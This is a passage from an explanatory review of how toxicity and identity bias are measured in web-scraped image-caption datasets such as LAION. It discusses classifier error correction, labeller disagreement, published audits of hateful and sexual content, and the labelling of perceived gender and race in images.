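The tests therefore indicate only that newer models are much less likely to rate a simple sentence as toxic because it contains an identity term. Nobody has shown that their false-positive rates on captions are similar enough across groups for comparing those groups. Many caption auditors also use downloadable classifiers that are older than these models.

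### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If an auditor knows the classifier's error rates, the formula for the measured share can be solved for the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem when a disease is rare:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For term A, this gives (0.340% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), or 0.3%. For term B, it gives (1.237% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), which is also 0.3%, so the correction removes the false gap.

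In practice, the auditor has to estimate the error rates from human-labelled captions. Suppose people label 1,000 captions containing B as harmless, and the classifier flags 10 of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Using the lower end of the interval gives a corrected toxic share for B of 0.9%, three times the true figure, while using the upper end gives −0.8%, which is impossible.

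The correction is unstable because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Most of B's measured 1.24% consists of false positives, so a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can be larger than the true toxic share. If the true toxic share were 30%, the same uncertainty would hardly matter, because the corrected share would fall between 29% and 31%. Estimating B's false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 labelled harmless captions, and the corrected share could still be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.4%.

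Using one average false-positive rate for all terms is worse than making no correction. With 0.55% for both terms, the corrected shares are −0.26% for A and 0.86% for B, and the false gap grows from 0.90 to 1.13 percentage points. The correction subtracts the same amount from both shares, then divides, which magnifies the difference. Yue and Vance report a real case in which toxicity, measured with Haiku's labels, rose by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply. The textbook correction increased this to 2.02, although toxicity fell by 0.12 points per level when measured with human labels.

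An auditor can still use the formula to test how fragile a result is, by calculating how large a difference in false-positive rates would explain the gap between two terms. The gap is weak evidence about the corpus if a difference of 0.9 percentage points would explain it, but classifier error is a much less likely explanation if the difference would have to be 20 points.

### Quoted abuse, reclaimed words and missed hate

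Some false positives arise because the classifier can't distinguish using an insult, as when someone calls a person a "cripple", from mentioning it, as when a museum label explains why the word is offensive. Many news reports, court documents and school posters also only mention the word.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the models that Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 test cases that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations often mentioned the quotation but still gave the quoted words as grounds for the flag. The errors were spread evenly across groups, but they could still distort an audit, because some groups' captions probably quote abuse more often than others'. If such quotations appeared in 5% of the captions for one term and 1% for another, and the model wrongly flagged 16% of those captions, the errors would add 0.8 percentage points to the first term's toxic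 share and 0.16 to the second's.

Whether it is an error to flag a caption that quotes abuse depends on the purpose of the audit. If a caption quotes anti-Muslim graffiti on a mosque, an auditor measuring how often captions attack Muslims should exclude it. An auditor worried that a model will learn to connect Muslims with abusive words might keep it, since those words are still in the training text. The best solution is to count quoted abuse separately.

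Reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem. "Dykes on Bikes lead the Pride parade" uses the name a lesbian motorcycle club chose for itself, but a classifier may rate the caption as toxic because it contains a slur. The image might make the meaning clear, but the classifier scores only the text.

Classifiers also miss hate speech more often for some groups than for others. On the shared templates, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex. This barely narrowed the gap, and Hy4 began to miss more hate against immigrants because the definition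 didn't mention them.

When hateful captions are rare, these misses have little effect on their measured share. If 0.3% of captions about women were hateful, a miss rate 8.3 percentage points higher would lower the measured share by about 0.025 percentage points. The misses matter more after a person has removed the false positives, because the remaining count of hateful captions would then be about a tenth too low for women compared with other groups.

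Polite or indirect hate is harder to detect. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) includes a post about Asian people that recommends stopping "them" from coming to the country. The post contains no insult or identity term, so both the classifier and the term list would miss a caption like it.

### When people disagree about the label

Correcting for classifier errors requires correct labels, and people don't always agree on them. Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 people in the United States to label statements about eight groups. They used 2,520 statements from ToxiGen and added versions set in invented conversations, for 6,822 posts in total. Each post received six ratings, three from members of the group it was about and three from other people.

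Group members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of the posts. For most groups, including women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but for Asian people they more often missed harm that members recognised. If only outsiders labelled the captions in an audit, they might therefore overstate the toxic share for "woman" and understate it for "Asian", and more labelling by the same people would not reveal the problem.

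Existing tools matched the group members' labels poorly. Perspective's output matched the labels on 58.6% of the test posts, OpenAI's moderation service's on 63.6% and the language model o4-mini's on 69.7%. About 40% of the posts in the dataset were toxic, so labeling every post harmless would have been about 60% accurate. Perspective's accuracy ranged from 50.7% on posts about Black people to 69.2% on posts about women.

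Most captions are far less contentious than these posts, so disagreement across a whole corpus would be much lower. But an auditor who checks the captions a classifier flags will be reading the contentious ones.

Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating the group members' labels as the standard. Their best evidence is the disagreement between the labels, since the people a statement is about have a strong claim to judge whether it demeans them. Their training results are weaker support, because a model trained on members' labels reached 75.2% accuracy and one trained on everyone's labels reached 74.9%, a difference of about two posts in a test set of 669. Members of a group also disagree with each other. An audit is most informative if it publishes the toxic share under both sets of labels, so that readers can see whether the ranking of terms changes.

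### Checking the result

The easiest check is to score the captions with several classifiers. If they rank the terms differently, the finding depends on the choice of classifier. If they agree, the auditor can rule out an error specific to one model, but not an error they share. All four models in Wang and Song's study were wrong on the same 26 test cases, while independent errors would have produced about three such cases. Nearly all 26 were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck's definition doesn't protect, so the models all classified hate speech more broadly than the benchmark does. Yue and Vance likewise found that all seven language models they tested over-flagged "you".

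A counterfactual swap directly tests how a group's name affects the classifier's scores. The auditor takes harmless captions that contain "Christian", replaces the word with "Muslim", and scores both versions. If the classifier flags many more captions after the swap, it is reacting to the word. Real captions make a better test than templates because Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real text. The auditor can also generate thousands of pairs without labelling both versions of each caption.

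However, some swaps make the caption unnatural, as when "gay bar" becomes "straight bar" or "Muslim woman in a hijab" becomes "Christian woman in a hijab". Swaps also don't measure how toxic the original captions are. They can show that a classifier treats two terms differently, but finding no difference doesn't prove that the measured shares of toxic captions are right, because the captions for each term also differ in dialect, topic and how often they quote abuse.

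Auditors can measure the toxic share only by having people read captions, with a separate sample for each term. Starting with the flagged captions is most efficient. If terms A and B each appear in 20,000 captions, with the same error rates as before, the classifier flags 68 captions for A and 247 for B. People could read all 315 in a few hours and would find 48 toxic captions for each term, which would eliminate the false gap.

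That gives a toxic share of 0.24% for both terms instead of the true 0.3%, because the classifier missed 12 toxic captions in each set. The comparison is fair only if the classifier misses about the same proportion of toxic captions for each term, and Wang and Song's results for women give reason to doubt that it does. Finding the missed captions takes much more work. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged captions would contain fewer than one missed caption on average, so the auditor should sample by score band instead of at random.

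Yue and Vance developed a more systematic version of this approach. Their method uses the model's scores to choose which comments people label, records each comment's chance of selection, and uses the human labels to correct the model's predictions. For trends such as the one across reply levels, the estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. Captions would probably need more, because 7.6% of those news comments were toxic, far above the base rate in a typical caption corpus. For a rare term with only 200 captions, the auditor can have people read them all instead of using the classifier.

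## What audits of web-scraped captions have found

Several teams have measured sexual content, hate speech or toxicity in image-text corpora, mostly LAION's. Their results give a fair idea of how much of this material the corpora contain, but are much less informative about which groups it concerns. Most audits didn't sort captions by identity term, and those that did measured something other than toxicity.

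### Sexual content around identity terms

The first audit of LAION-400M, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), began with a search website that LAION released with the corpus. Anyone could type a phrase and see the images whose CLIP embeddings were closest to it. In the version available on 12 September 2021, searches for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty", "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother"), "big" and "small" all returned images from pornographic websites, although none of these words has a sexual meaning. Some of the images showed rape.

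These searches prove that the images were in the corpus, but not that they were common. A results page shows only the few closest matches out of 413 million, so a small number of explicit images could fill it. The search also relies on CLIP to rank matches, and CLIP may link "Latina" with pornography regardless of what the captions contain. The team recognised this problem and then counted captions directly.

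For the count, the researchers searched every caption in LAION-400M for "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Latina" and "Nun", three terms that had repeatedly returned explicit images. They then checked whether each matching caption or its image's web address contained any of seven strings: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a swear word.

| Term | Captions with the term | Also contain a listed string | Share | Of these, tagged NSFW by LAION |
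|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34% | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28% | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16% | 273 |

The shares are probably too high, because the team describe a simple check for whether the strings were present, which can match parts of harmless words. "Hot" appears in "photo", "hotel" and "shot", "sex" in "unisex" and "Essex", and "rape" in "drapes". Image addresses often include the word "photo", so a harmless portrait could easily count as explicit.

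They also don't report what share of all captions contain one of the seven strings, so readers can't calculate how much more common the strings are in captions with a given identity term than in captions overall. The gap between "Desi" and "Nun" is better evidence than either figure alone, since words like "photo" should inflate both shares. But the team picked these terms because searches for them had returned pornography, so the results can't be generalized to all identity terms.

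The last column shows that LAION's own tag rarely agreed with the word search. LAION had tagged 9,327 of the 11,782 "Desi" pairs as "unlikely" to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the tag was unreliable. They may be right, but if many of the matches were only web addresses containing "photo", the tag was correct for those images and the word search was wrong. Checking a random sample of the images would settle the question.

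The audit had practical consequences despite these weaknesses. Google had trained its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, and Imagen's developers cited the audit's findings as one reason for judging the model unsuitable for public use at that time. Birhane and colleagues reproduce the developers' statement in their 2023 paper.

Díaz and colleagues used classifiers instead of word lists to examine sexual content in LAION-400M. For six entities representing queer identities, they ran one classifier to identify the topics of the captions and another to detect sexual content in the images. Many of the most common topics were sexual. Even for "heterosexuality", the most common topic was "LGBT Porn", which the researchers take to mean that the word is associated with a subgenre of pornographic videos. They warn that filtering out sexual content might remove nearly half the instances of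 some identity terms, so developers might have to add other examples to replace them.

That warning matters to anyone cleaning a corpus, but it rests on a rough estimate. Díaz and colleagues call the analysis a toy example of their framework and give no error rates for the classifiers. If the image classifier flags harmless pictures of same-sex couples more often than similar pictures of other couples, the estimate of "nearly half" is too high. The researchers also don't report what share of ordinary captions about people the same filter would remove.

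The two audits support the conclusion that some terms for women and for queer people often appear alongside sexual material in this corpus. They reached it using different terms and methods, which makes it fairly convincing, although the size of the association is uncertain. Neither audit measured toxicity, which is separate from sexual content because a caption advertising a pornographic film may contain no insult or hostility, and a caption that abuses gay men may have nothing to do with sex.

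### Whether CLIP filtering favours offensive captions

In 2021, Birhane and colleagues tested their suspicion that CLIP filtering might favour offensive captions, using a well-known photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. They wrote two captions, one describing a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag and the other a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the same flag. CLIP gave the accurate caption a similarity of 0.28 and the demeaning one 0.31. LAION-400M's cut-off was 0.3, so only the demeaning caption would have passed the filter.

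Barack Obama's official portrait produced a similar result. A caption calling him a former president scored below 0.3, while one repeating the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya and held office illegally scored above 0.3.

The astronaut captions differ in more than the insult, however. The demeaning one also mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, both visible in the picture, and CLIP gives higher scores to text that describes what an image shows. A fairer test would change only "astronaut" to "housewife". The team argues that such examples were very easy to produce, and they published a notebook so that others could try more. They note that several accurate captions for standard test images score below 0.3, so the filter also discards plenty of good text.

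The test shows that CLIP can score an offensive caption higher than an accurate one, but not how often this happens in scraped data, because the researchers invented the captions. An auditor could measure the overall effect of CLIP filtering on CommonPool, which has not been CLIP-filtered, by comparing the share of toxic captions before and after applying the filter. If CLIP tends to score offensive captions higher, the share should rise.

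### Hateful text in a larger corpus

*Into the LAION's Den*, the 2023 audit, asked whether a bigger corpus contains proportionally more hate. Birhane and colleagues took 100,000 captions from each of the 32 files that make up LAION-400M and the 128 files that make up LAION-2B-en. They scored the captions with pysentimiento, whose training data covers only hate against women and immigrants. For a threshold *t*, they define

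Hate Content Rate (*t*) = 100 × (sampled captions with a score above *t*) ÷ (captions sampled)

The team calculated a rate for each of pysentimiento's three scores (hateful, targeted and aggressive) and an "any of the three" rate, which counts a caption if at least one score exceeds the threshold (0.5 in the main results).

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
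| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
| Flagged captions in the sample | About 9,500 | About 44,000 |
| Implied number in the whole corpus | About 1.2 million | About 8 million |
| CLIP cut-off for English text | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The paper's abstract reports that hate content increased by nearly 12%. This is a relative increase, not a rise of 12 percentage points. It is also deliberately cautious, because it compares the lowest plausible rate for the larger corpus with the highest plausible rate for the smaller one:

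(0.341 − 0.304) ÷ 0.304 ≈ 12%

The central estimate of the share of captions flagged is about 15% higher for LAION-2B-en, a difference of 0.046 percentage points, or 46 more flagged captions per 100,000. That is a small change in the share, but LAION-2B-en is more than five times as large, so it contains nearly 7 million more flagged captions.

The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper also compares the rates of individual files and reports a very large effect (Cohen's *d* of 2.64, meaning that the average rates differ by 2.64 times the typical spread between files). This second test adds little, because *d* depends on how many captions are scored per file. With 100,000 captions per file and a rate near 0.3%, chance alone would spread the files' rates by about 0.018 percentage points, and the gap of 0.046 points is roughly two and a half times that.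 Scoring more captions per file would shrink the spread and raise *d*, even if the corpora stayed the same. The test confirms that the difference is real for this classifier, but a high *d* here doesn't mean the difference is large.

Scale may not have caused the increase. LAION also lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two corpora, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. Their own hypothesis is that LAION drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. Their design can't separate these two explanations, and a comparison of two corpora is weak evidence for a general law about size.

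An auditor could easily answer part of the question by recalculating the rate for LAION-2B-en using only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.30, since LAION's files list the similarity of every pair. If the rate fell to about 0.298%, the looser filter would be the likely cause, but if it stayed near 0.344%, there would have to be another explanation. The comparison would be fair only if LAION calculated both sets of similarities with the same version of CLIP.

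The classifier, pysentimiento, is a more basic weakness. A tool that wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 330 would produce a Hate Content Rate of 0.3% in a corpus with no hate, and the paper gives no error rate from human-labelled captions. The claim that the larger corpus is worse rests on pysentimiento alone, and the increase could also come from a larger share of the kinds of text it misreads. *What's In My Big Data?* used a different classifier and flagged 1.09% of LAION-2B-en, about three times the rate in this audit, which shows how much the measured level depends on the tool.

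### Which rate is 0.298%?

The 2023 paper reports 0.298% both as the "any of the three" rate for LAION-400M and, in the next passage, as the average "hateful" rate of the corpus's files. It does the same with 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. The team sampled equally from every file, so the average across files equals the rate for the whole sample, and averaging can't explain why the two rates match.

The two rates could agree to three decimal places only if almost every caption flagged as targeted or aggressive was also flagged as hateful, with no more than about 32 exceptions in a sample of 3.2 million. But two of the five example captions in an earlier version of the paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, are exceptions. A T-shirt slogan telling the reader to shut up scored 0.559 for targeted and 0.395 for hateful. A plea for somebody to burn a man's trousers scored 0.517 for aggressive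 and 0.401 for hateful.

So the true rates very probably differ, and one of the labels is probably wrong. Neither version of the paper resolves this. Any error is unlikely to change the comparison between the corpora, because the same ambiguity affects both figures and the larger corpus had the higher rate on each of the three scores. But anyone who quotes 0.298% as the share of hateful captions should mention the doubt. The team published their code and data, so a recount should be possible.

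The audit doesn't break down either rate by identity term, so a corpus could have a higher Hate Content Rate than another even if its hateful text is spread more evenly across groups.

### Hateful captions beside acceptable pictures

LAION provided an NSFW score that users could filter on to remove unsafe material. A classifier computes the score from the image's CLIP embedding alone, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). LAION recommended a threshold of 0.5 and reported 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images. Birhane and colleagues tested whether this image filter would also remove hateful text.

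In the LAION-2B-en sample, an image's NSFW score correlated weakly with its caption's scores for hateful (0.227), targeted (0.215) and aggressive (0.076) text, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet 6.25% of captions counted as hateful when the image scored at least 0.5 for NSFW, about 26 times the rate of 0.24% among the other pairs. The correlation is low because nearly all pairs have a safe image and a harmless caption, and most unsafe images have harmless captions too.

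The paper describes the hateful text left after image filtering as "trace amounts", which is fair for the filtered corpus, but filtering may leave most of the hateful text in place. If the hateful rate for the whole sample is 0.344%, the two shares imply that about 1.7% of images scored 0.5 or more. Filtering out those images would remove only about a third of the hateful captions. The other two thirds, equivalent to about 5.5 million captions in LAION-2B-en, would stay because their images scored below 0.5.

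Sexual text may explain much of the link between the two scores. Several of the example captions with the highest hateful scores describe pornography, so pysentimiento may be giving high scores to sexual language about women in captions for explicit images. A reader might reasonably call some of that text hateful and some merely explicit, but the score doesn't distinguish the two.

In their appendix, Birhane and colleagues report a minimum hateful score of 0.501 for captions beside unsafe images, but in their main results more than 91% of those captions score 0.25 or below. These figures can't describe the same set of captions. The appendix most likely covers only the captions already flagged as hateful, in which case the main results stand.

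The researchers also read some of the captions and found text about sexual violence against women next to inoffensive images. The 2021 audit had found similar pairs, with captions that described the picture correctly but also contained offensive tags. The researchers recommend filtering text and images together, and publishing the raw scores from several detectors instead of a single safe-or-unsafe label. Users could then set their own thresholds, since someone illustrating children's stories needs a stricter filter than someone generating stock photographs.

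A much smaller corpus shows the same gap between text and images. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* examines the 558,000 image-caption pairs used to pretrain LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Detoxify flagged 892 captions. The images were screened with LlavaGuard, a safety model whose nine categories include hate, violence, nudity, weapons and drugs, animal cruelty and disasters, and 7,111 remained flagged after Command R+ checked its output.

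The team removed all 7,531 pairs flagged by either method, about 1.3% of the data. The methods flagged 7,111 images and 892 captions, so both must have flagged the same 472 pairs. If toxic captions and unsafe images were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 11 pairs. The two therefore tend to occur together, but an audit of the captions alone would have found only 12% of the removed pairs.

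The image categories are much broader than toxicity, so the 12% doesn't measure how much abuse a text audit misses. A photograph of a flood or a rifle could fall under one of them without demeaning anyone, although LlavaGuard's rules allow educational and artistic uses. The paper reports no human check of the flagged pairs and leaves an evaluation by users to future work. It also doesn't report which groups the removed captions or images concerned, so we can't tell whether the cleaned dataset is fairer than the original, though it is probably milder.

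### The missing table

There appears to be no published table of toxicity by identity term for any image-text corpus, and the closest results are each missing one part of such a table.

*What's In My Big Data?* measured toxicity in LAION-2B-en as a whole. It also measured sentiment in text that mentions demographic terms, but sentiment is a poor substitute for toxicity. A caption about a Jewish cemetery may sound negative without being abusive, and a leering compliment to a woman may sound positive.

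*ToViLaG* (2023) describes running Perspective API on every caption in three image-text datasets: COCO and Flickr30K, whose captions people wrote for researchers, and CC12M, which contains text from the web. It reports the number of toxic captions in each dataset but not which groups those captions name. The researchers wanted toxic examples for experiments on models and found so few that they rewrote other captions to make more.

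*From Pixels to Prose* compares Detoxify scores for original and model-written captions, again without examining identity terms. Girrbach and colleagues calculated the Hate Content Rate for the full LAION-400M and split it by the gender of the people in the images rather than by the words in the captions.

| Audit | Corpus | What it measured | Results by identity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues, 2021 | LAION-400M | Sexual words in captions and web addresses | Three terms, with no base rate |
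| Birhane and colleagues, 2023 | Samples of LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en | Hate speech | None |
| Díaz and colleagues | LAION-400M | Topics and sexual images | Six entities |
| *What's In My Big Data?* | LAION-2B-en | Toxicity and sentiment | Sentiment only |
| *ToViLaG* | COCO, Flickr30K, CC12M | Toxicity | None |
| *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* | LLaVA's pretraining data | Toxic captions and unsafe images | None |
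| Girrbach and colleagues | LAION-400M | Hate speech | None, but split by gender seen in the image |

Wang and Levy published mean toxicity for 25 terms in two text-only corpora, company filings and C4. The same method could be applied to captions.

Auditing all of LAION-400M's captions would take little computing power. The caption files take up 54 GB, which fits on a laptop, and a classifier that handles 1,000 captions a second would finish in under five days. Reusing the 2023 samples would be quicker, but they are too small for most identity terms. "Latina" appears in 37,769 of LAION-400M's captions, so a sample of 3.2 million should contain about 290 of them. At a Hate Content Rate of 0.298%, fewer than one of those would count as hateful on average. The full corpus should yield about 113, enough to detect a large difference.

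Checking whether the classifier's flags are correct for each term is harder, because people have to read the captions, which can be distressing. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe report that those who went through LAION-400M for the 2021 audit experienced discomfort, nausea and headaches, and worked away from their offices to avoid exposing colleagues to the images.

### Why audits are hard to repeat

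Many of LAION's image links no longer work. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) tried 1,004,277 links from the two largest parts of the re-released corpus. They recovered 464,161 images (46%) that matched LAION's records, compared with the 90.7% that Girrbach and colleagues had recovered from LAION-400M in 2022.

Dead links make it harder to check captions against their pictures, for example to see whether the "Latina" captions with a listed string really accompanied explicit images. They don't affect an audit that only scores captions. The surviving images may also be unrepresentative. If websites take down abusive or illegal pictures faster than ordinary ones, an auditor who downloads the corpus now will see a cleaner version than the one developers trained on.

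The withdrawal of LAION-5B also makes the 2023 audit hard to repeat exactly. An auditor who starts now can download the cleaned 2024 re-release, but any change in the Hate Content Rate of its English part might come from the pairs that LAION removed. Some researchers still have the original files, but those include links to suspected child sexual abuse material, so keeping or sharing them may be illegal. The simplest solution is for future audits to publish each pair's scores with an identifier, so that others can recalculate the results for the pairs that remain.

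Outsiders can't do even this much for most commercial models. According to passages from Google's papers reproduced by Birhane and colleagues, Imagen was trained on about 460 million image-text pairs from internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION. Parti, another Google image generator, used LAION-400M and two internal collections. An outside auditor can examine the LAION portion, but not the internal data or the effect of the filters that Google applied to it.

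Disclosure laws have made these corpora only slightly more transparent. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, companies name the main public datasets, give the amount of data in broad ranges, and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10% for large companies). California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, and whether they include personal information.

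Neither law requires a company to release captions, toxicity scores or counts of how often the data names each social group. If a summary shows that a developer used LAION-5B, an auditor can study the public files. For privately scraped data, the EU's list of domains is the most useful disclosure, because an auditor could collect alt-text from the same websites and score it. This would still only estimate the developer's starting data, since the summary doesn't identify which image-text pairs the developer kept after filtering or which captions a model later rewrote.

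## Identity and harm that only the image shows

Counting identity terms in captions misses anyone whose group the caption doesn't name. For example, a photo of a woman in a headscarf asleep on a train might have the alt-text "Lazy commuter snoring again". Anyone who sees the pair will connect the rude remark with her, but a caption search for "woman" or "Muslim" won't find it.

A count also misses captions that are harmful only when combined with their image. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment beside roses and an insult beside a skunk. A classifier that scores only the text gives both pairs the same score.

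To find people the text doesn't name, an auditor needs labels for who appears in the pictures. Detecting insults that depend on the picture requires a model that judges picture and text together, and hardly anyone has tried this on a training corpus.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the perceived gender and race of people in LAION-400M, which may differ from how those people identify. To find the people, they ran the object detector YOLO11 on the 376 million images they had recovered. It drew about 270 million boxes, one for each person it detected (the paper gives both 276.8 million and 267.4 million). They set the detector to keep doubtful cases because they could discard false detections later but couldn't recover people it had missed. One annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't human,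 and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

The team then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images, so about 29% of the images show a person large enough to label.

For gender, the team used three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to label 3 million boxes as containing only men, only women, both, or nobody whose gender was clear. They kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, with a looser rule for some of the "both" cases, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier that could label the whole corpus. The classifier matched the agreed label for 97.2% of the test boxes, but these were probably easier than average because the models had agreed on nearly all of them too. On two datasets with human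 labels, its accuracy was 95% and 90%.

The team found training boxes for race by searching captions for country names and other terms for seven categories. All three models confirmed the keyword's category for 33.5% of the boxes found with keywords for Black people, but only 2.7% of those found with keywords for Latino people. The finished classifier matched the agreed category for 87% of test boxes.

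About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The classifier labelled about 28% of the people as White, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. The same tools gave a similar mix for CC12M, another scraped corpus, so the imbalance isn't unique to LAION-400M.

The labels also help identify false matches in a term list. Of the 1.78 million captions that contain "China" or "Chinese", only 24% come with an image in which the team found a man or a woman. The other images may show only places or objects.

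### Crime words, sentiment and hate scores

Labelling the people in the images let the team examine the text that accompanies each group, even when the text doesn't name that group. They searched the alt-text for 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole dataset. They left out images with unclear or mixed identities.

change = (group's share of images with a crime word ÷ group's share of all images) − 1

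A group that makes up 10% of all images and 15% of those with a crime word has a change of +50%. Adding 1 to the change gives a lift, because the division works equally well in either direction:

P(group | crime word) ÷ P(group) = P(crime word | group) ÷ P(crime word)

| Perceived group | Change | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 1.57 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 |
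| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 |
| White | −22% | 0.78 |
| East Asian | −22% | 0.78 |

Among images with a clear identity, captions for images of Middle Eastern people are therefore about three times as likely as captions in general to contain a crime word. This association is large, but it isn't with toxic text. The list of crime words includes "thug" and "terrorist", but also "acquittal", "prosecution", "corruption" and "battery". "Minister launches campaign against corruption" would match, and so would a shop's caption for a photo of a man holding a drill with a spare battery. In a news picture, the person might be the detective, the lawyer or the victim. A toxicity classifier would probably give most such captions a low score, but it might give a high score to "nobody wants you here", which contains no crime word.

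Nearly all of the 59 words common enough to test individually were associated more with men than with women. The team compared individual words only for gender, so readers can't tell whether the figure for Middle Eastern people comes mainly from "terrorist" or from a wider range of words. The difference matters because a long war can fill a corpus with captions about terrorism that aren't insults.

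The team measured sentiment with VADER, which looks up words in a rated list and combines the ratings into a score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They ignored captions that scored zero. Of the remaining captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% of those for images of women. Captions for images of Middle Eastern people had the highest negative share of any racial group, at 40%. A trained sentiment classifier confirmed the difference between men and women.

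By contrast, Girrbach and colleagues ran pysentimiento on the captions and found a higher Hate Content Rate for images of women than for images of men on all three of the tool's scores. One reason may be that pysentimiento's training data covers hate against women but not against men. The team also noticed that many of the high hateful scores were for sexual content.

Men fare worse on crime words and sentiment, probably in large part because of news reports, while women fare worse on hate scores, probably in large part because of pornography. An auditor could test the explanation for women by removing images with a high NSFW score and recalculating the hate rate for each gender. If the gap nearly closed, the original rate would mostly have measured how often women appear in explicit material. The team split the hate scores by gender but not by race, so the audit gives no hate rate for Middle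 Eastern people, the group with the strongest link to crime words.

### How far to trust the labels

Two people labelled 648 of the images by hand. The team measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For race, the classifier agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The average kappa between the classifier and a person was 0.638, and the kappa between the two people was 0.654.

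Human perception is an unreliable standard here, and a classifier that copies it can't be expected to do much better. The two people often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East or Southeast Asian. They might agree even less on a random sample, because the team chose these images to include every category the classifier assigns.

Classifier mistakes that depend on the scene could create differences between groups, whereas random mistakes would usually shrink them. The training images for "Middle Eastern" came from captions that named countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and many were probably news photographs. If the classifier learned to associate uniforms or dusty streets with being Middle Eastern, it would apply the label more often to the pictures whose captions mention crime.

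A hypothetical example shows how much classifier error could matter. Suppose Middle Eastern people make up 4% of all labelled images and 4% of those with a crime word. If the classifier wrongly gave the label to 8% of the other people in crime-related images, and to nobody elsewhere, the group's share of those images would rise to 11.7%, a change of +192%. An error rate that uneven seems unlikely, so some of the association is probably real, but the 206% figure is too uncertain to quote as exact. The team could check for this error by running the classifier on images cropped to the face.

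The classifier found no clear racial cue in more than half of the boxes and left them unlabelled, so the results for race describe only people whose appearance fitted a category. In tests, the classifier left White people unlabelled more often than other groups, so their true share of the corpus is probably higher than 28%.

The gender labels are binary. The team explain that pictures rarely show whether someone is non-binary, and that current models almost never classify anyone that way. In one dataset with human labels, annotators labeled less than 1% of people as non-binary. This is a fair account of what the tools can do, but the binary labels mean the audit has no result for non-binary people.

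The most basic limitation is that alt-text describes an image or the page around it, not a particular person. "Robber flees after attack on shopkeeper" may accompany a picture of the shopkeeper alone, and the audit would associate a crime word with the shopkeeper's group. Dropping images that show both men and women prevents some of these errors but doesn't establish whom the caption is about. A reviewer could estimate how often the person shown is the one accused by reading a few hundred captions for each group alongside the pictures.

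### Whether to label people by appearance

A serious objection to inferring identity from images is that a photograph doesn't reveal who someone is. A classifier that labels a trans man "female" misgenders him, and Girrbach and colleagues themselves call misgendering a direct harm. Racial categories are social conventions, but applying one set of them to 200 million people can make them look like facts, and later researchers may copy them without asking where they came from. Someone could also use the same classifiers for surveillance.

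The team reply that models already treat people differently based on how they look, so tracing that behaviour to the training data requires labels for appearance. They analyse groups and make no claims about individuals. They rule out uses such as predictive policing and commercial profiling, and they share the gender and race labels only with people who request them and accept the terms. They would prefer future datasets in which people describe themselves.

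This is a good defence of the statistics but a weaker one of labelling every person, because a random sample of a few million images would probably have produced similar figures for crime words and sentiment. The full set is mainly useful for rare words, which the team needed when they compared the data with trained models. The restricted access also protects less than it seems to, because the team planned to publish a written description of each person without restriction. Some of these descriptions include "a woman" or "traditional Middle Eastern attire", so anyone could rebuild many of the restricted labels by searching the public text.

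### Starting from faces

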